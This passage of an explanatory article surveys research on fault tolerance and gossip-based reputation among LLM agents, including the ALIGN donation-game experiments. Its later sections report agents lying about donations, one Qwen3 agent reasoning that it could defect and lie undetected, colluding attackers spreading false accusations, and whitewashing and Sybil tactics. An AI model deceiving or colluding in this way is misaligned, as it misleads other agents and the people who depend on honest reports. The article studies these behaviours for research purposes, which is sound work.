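| One agent | 66.0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, fixed roles | 70.5% | 7.4% |
| C+I, with added agents that challenge and inspect the work | 68.1% | 4.5% |
| RTADev, fixed roles | 66.3% | 21.9% |
| AgentVerse, which organises itself | 66.5% | 32.9% |
| EvoMAC, which organises itself | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% |

Having several agents gave little protection against crashes by itself. In a team of specialists, a crash removes a role that no other agent fills, so MetaGPT did almost as badly as a single agent. On web applications, MetaGPT fell from 42.1% to 4.8% and AgentVerse from 52.0% to 12.0%.

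MA-Mesh puts a small proxy program beside each agent, and all messages pass through these proxies. If an agent does not answer before a time-out, the proxy has a separate "meta-agent" create a replacement with the same role, then resends the request. In the programming test, the proxies detected every crash. Lee and colleagues also added this layer to MetaGPT without changing how its agents work together, which raised its success rate by an average of 43.7 percentage points. The replacements therefore probably explain most of the gain.

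The design depends on a central meta-agent to create replacements. It also relies on a time-out, so it may replace an agent that is only slow. Gossip could spread news of a crash and keep copies of the crashed agent's notes, but some agent or program would still have to take over that agent's role.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents running but dropped, delayed or corrupted their messages. They did this in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three models. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for teams working in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchical teams.

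Nearly all of the decentralised teams' advantage comes from one point in the work, when one agent hands evidence to the next. When that evidence was lost, flat teams did about 66.5 percentage points better, because the receiving agent could usually get it by another route. When the lost message was a request or a tool's result, the three types of team differed by less than 0.7 points. Replacing the model recovered at most 4.5% of the failures, while changing to a flat team recovered between 19.3% and 27.0%.

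Gossip relies on the same effect, since each node can receive the news by many routes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the principle, although its agents didn't contact random peers. But recovery failed when the same fault affected every route to the evidence, as it would for a gossiping group cut off by a partition.

About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign. That share was 76.2% when only part of a message was missing, because the rest still read like a complete message and the next agent accepted it. Records with required fields for the claim and its evidence would let an ordinary program detect the gap before a model reads the message.

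Neither study used a team that coordinated by gossip. No one appears to have published an experiment that crashes members of such a team, or splits it in half, in the middle of a task and compares it with the same agents using a planner or a shared store.

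## Agents that gossip about each other's conduct

The teams described so far work towards a common goal. Agents that represent different companies may not, and one of them can gain by accepting help and never returning it. Agents that deal with each other often can stop helping a partner that gives nothing back, but agents that rarely meet twice need to learn how a new partner has treated others. Gossip in the everyday sense provides that information. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* defines it as a sender telling a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of the message.

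Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on information about how agents have treated others. For example, agent 3 helps agent 1 after learning that agent 1 helped agent 2.

### The donation game

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can cooperate in this way. Its main test is the donation game, in which two agents meet and one, the donor, decides whether to help the other.

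| Donor's choice | Donor gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +5 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 |

No two agents meet more than once, and each agent alternates between donor and recipient. If everyone cooperates, each agent gains 2 per meeting on average. If everyone defects, nobody gains anything. But a donor always saves 1 by defecting, and the recipient can never retaliate.

Now suppose that each recipient reports the donor's choice to the whole group, and that donors refuse to help anyone with a report of defection. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit, and γ (the discount factor) the value of a payoff at the next meeting compared with the same payoff now. A donor then compares

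```
cooperate:   −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …   =   (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)
defect:       0, and no help from anyone afterwards
```

Cooperation is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. Without reports it is never worthwhile, because nobody else learns what the donor did. Cooperation also fails in a game with a known last round, because nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before, and so on back to the start. Even with reports and no fixed end, a group in which everyone defects can stay that way, since a lone helper gets nothing back.

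Under this argument, recipients have no positive reason to tell the truth, because a recipient's payoff is the same whatever it reports. If reporting reduced that payoff at all, a self-interested agent would stay silent.

The proof also omits the case where a donor with a good record meets a known defector. The rule requires the donor to refuse help, but the defector then truthfully reports the refusal, and the donor loses its good record. The donor would do better to give up 1 and help the defector, which undermines the punishment. The group can fix this by ignoring reports of refusals to help a known defector, but then its members have to agree on who the known defectors are.

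### What ALIGN's agents write and read

Zhu and colleagues call their method ALIGN, short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. Each meeting has three steps:

```
donor        reads its own history and the log of all earlier reports, then cooperates or defects
recipient    picks a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism)
             and writes a public message of under 150 words about the donor
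program      adds the message to the log, which every agent can read from then on
```

After an agent called Max defected repeatedly, one recipient chose criticism and wrote that this "undermines trust and reduces potential gains for all". An agent that later decides whether to help Max sees that message in the log. Donors also record their reasons, and one that cooperated wrote that defecting would save 1 now but lose donations of about 5 later.

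The prompts tell each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and don't tell it to cooperate. Nine agents play until every pair has met once, which takes 36 meetings. Each agent is the donor in four of them. In the open-ended version, the researchers tell the agents that the game has no fixed end, but stop it after 36 meetings. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated, averaged over five runs. Cooperation is in the agents' interest only in the second column of figures.

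| Model | Open-ended, no reports | Open-ended, reports | Known end, reports | Open-ended, reports, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classed as reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| *Classed as chat models* | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
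| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

Reports raised cooperation for all eight models, though the results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when they benefit from it, while chat models often cooperate even when they don't. GPT-4o Mini is the clearest example among the chat models. With reports, it cooperated at least 96% of the time, even in the two versions where it had nothing to gain, and without reports it still cooperated 36% of the time.

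The split between the two groups is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Two of the four chat models never cooperated in the game with a known end, and Kimi-K2 cooperated half the time at γ = 0.1. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking mode on and off, because the underlying model is the same. The two versions differ by at most six points in the first three columns, and the difference is clear only in the last.

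If stronger models follow their incentives more closely, reputation will restrain them only while they expect to interact with others again. An agent that a company starts for one job and shuts down afterwards has a known last interaction, and reputation would not restrain it in that interaction.

The gains carried over to some other games but not to every model. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, DeepSeek-V3.1, with thinking enabled, sold high-quality goods 99% of the time when buyers could post reviews but 11% when they could not. GPT-4o Mini earned about the same either way. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without reports.

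### When a defector joins

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defects and never writes reports. In an earlier version of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the other agents in the donation game helped the defector between 0% and 31% of the time, depending on the model, and one another between 60% and 100%. The later version adds that they helped the defector less as the number of meetings with it rose from 8 to 30.

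ALIGN reliably excluded defectors in the donation game, but not with every model in a second game, where both agents choose at once whether to help each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking off helped the defector every time but its ordinary partners only 68% of the time. Gemini and Llama also helped the defector more often than they helped one another.

### One log that everyone reads

In ALIGN, a recipient's message goes into a single log, and the program puts the whole log into every agent's prompt. No agent passes a message to another. In networking terms, this is a broadcast through a shared store. ALIGN is decentralised only in the sense that each agent makes its own decisions.

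The experiments provide no evidence about convergence speed, because every report reaches every agent before the next meeting. For larger groups, Zhu and colleagues suggest an external store where an agent looks up only the messages about its current partner, much like a review site. That would save tokens, but the group would depend on whoever runs the store.

Peer-to-peer gossip could carry the reports instead, and one of their tests suggests the reports could be very short. They replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. When nobody told the agents what the digits meant, cooperation among o4-mini agents fell from 98% to 20%. When all agents were told that 1 meant approval, o4-mini, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated at least 99% of the time. Weaker models still did better with full messages, and cooperation among Qwen3-235B agents fell from 69% to 36% with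 the digits. Capable models may therefore need only a record of who judged whom and the verdict, which ordinary programs can copy exactly, without the distortion that comes from retelling.

### What a slow report costs

Peer-to-peer gossip takes time, and a defector can use that time. Suppose a thousand agents pay one another 5 in advance for small jobs, and one agent takes the money and does nothing. It makes one deal after each round of gossip, always with a new customer. Every customer it cheats starts spreading a report by push with a fan-out of one. Calculating the averages round by round gives

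```
rounds since the first theft    agents with the report    chance that the next customer lacks it
             1                             2                            99.8%
             4                            30                              97%
             7                           216                              78%
             9                           564                              44%
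            12                           952                               5%
```

Summed over all rounds, those chances mean that the defector cheats about nine customers before the news spreads far enough to shut it out. With push-pull it cheats about six, and with an instant broadcast only one. Software can also make many deals at once, and a defector that makes ten per round would cheat nearly sixty customers under push, compared with ten under a broadcast. The loss depends on how fast the report spreads relative to how fast the defector trades, so agents that trade every second need gossip rounds much shorter than a second.

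Sirur and Muller's *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* studies attacks in which an agent exploits delays in the spread of reports about its conduct. In their simulations, attackers did clearly better when reports lagged. In an earlier paper, they noted that there were no well-reported instances of the attack, so its importance in practice is uncertain.

Delay can also damage cooperation among honest agents. Suppose agent 2 has heard that agent 1 is a defector and refuses to help it. Agent 3 has not heard this and still believes agent 1 is in good standing, so it marks agent 2 as a defector for refusing. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) describes how such disagreements make fair behaviour look unjustified and undermine cooperation.

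Their model alternates donation games with periods of peer-to-peer gossip. With no gossip, each agent has only its private opinions, and with unlimited gossip, all opinions agree. Cooperation needs a critical amount of gossip between these extremes. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, derived the same threshold from a more general theory. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, also found that cooperation needs a large quantity of gossip. These models concern simple simulated players, but they address how much gossip cooperation needs, which ALIGN's shared log leaves out.

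### False accusations

Agents in the ALIGN experiments sometimes lied or made mistakes. A Qwen3 agent that had received a donation from Jack wrote that Jack had defected and advised others to withhold help. A Gemini agent praised a donor who had given it nothing. The main results include these false messages, so the high cooperation rates show that a group can keep cooperating despite some of them.

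Zhu and colleagues argue that agents can compare public reports with their own experience. In the donation game, this check can only be indirect, because an agent has never met its next partner and so can't test a report about that partner. However, it can distrust a reporter who has criticised someone that treated the agent well.

In a harder test, donors could publish their own accounts alongside the recipients' reports, so a defector could claim to have cooperated. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on still cooperated every time and never lied. But cooperation fell from 69% to 0% for Qwen3-235B, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that in the first round, with no history to compare, it could defect and lie about it. The paper describes ALIGN as still promoting cooperation for most models, which is true of five out of eight.

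In the model from *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016), allowing deceptive players made reputations incoherent and caused cooperation to collapse. The three weaker models behaved similarly. Under the rule in the proof, donors never forgive, so one false report would permanently exclude an honest agent. The conference summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

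### Collusion

In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they discounted the false accusations and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. This is encouraging, but a larger group of attackers could write more reports praising its members than their victims write against them, and an agent that counts reports would then trust the attackers.

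### New names

A defector with a bad record can drop its name and return under another (whitewashing). It can also run many names at once to praise itself or accuse a rival (a Sybil attack). *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out that creating a new identity takes almost no effort in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key. A digital signature therefore shows which key signed a report but doesn't stop one agent from holding a hundred keys. Zhu and colleagues did not test either attack.

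Faster gossip doesn't solve whitewashing, because the report names an identity that the defector no longer uses. The usual remedy is to make newcomers earn trust first. In the example of the unpaid jobs, a defector steals 5 under each name with instant broadcast, so the group could require every newcomer, honest or not, to do unpaid work worth 5. With push gossip, the defector steals about 45 under each name, so the requirement would have to rise to about 45.

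Agents cannot take new names as easily when someone can verify which company is behind each agent. Even then, a company can replace the model or code behind a trusted name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not deal directly with such replacements. It also says that existing work has not fully addressed the convergence of reputations when agents broadcast only within groups.
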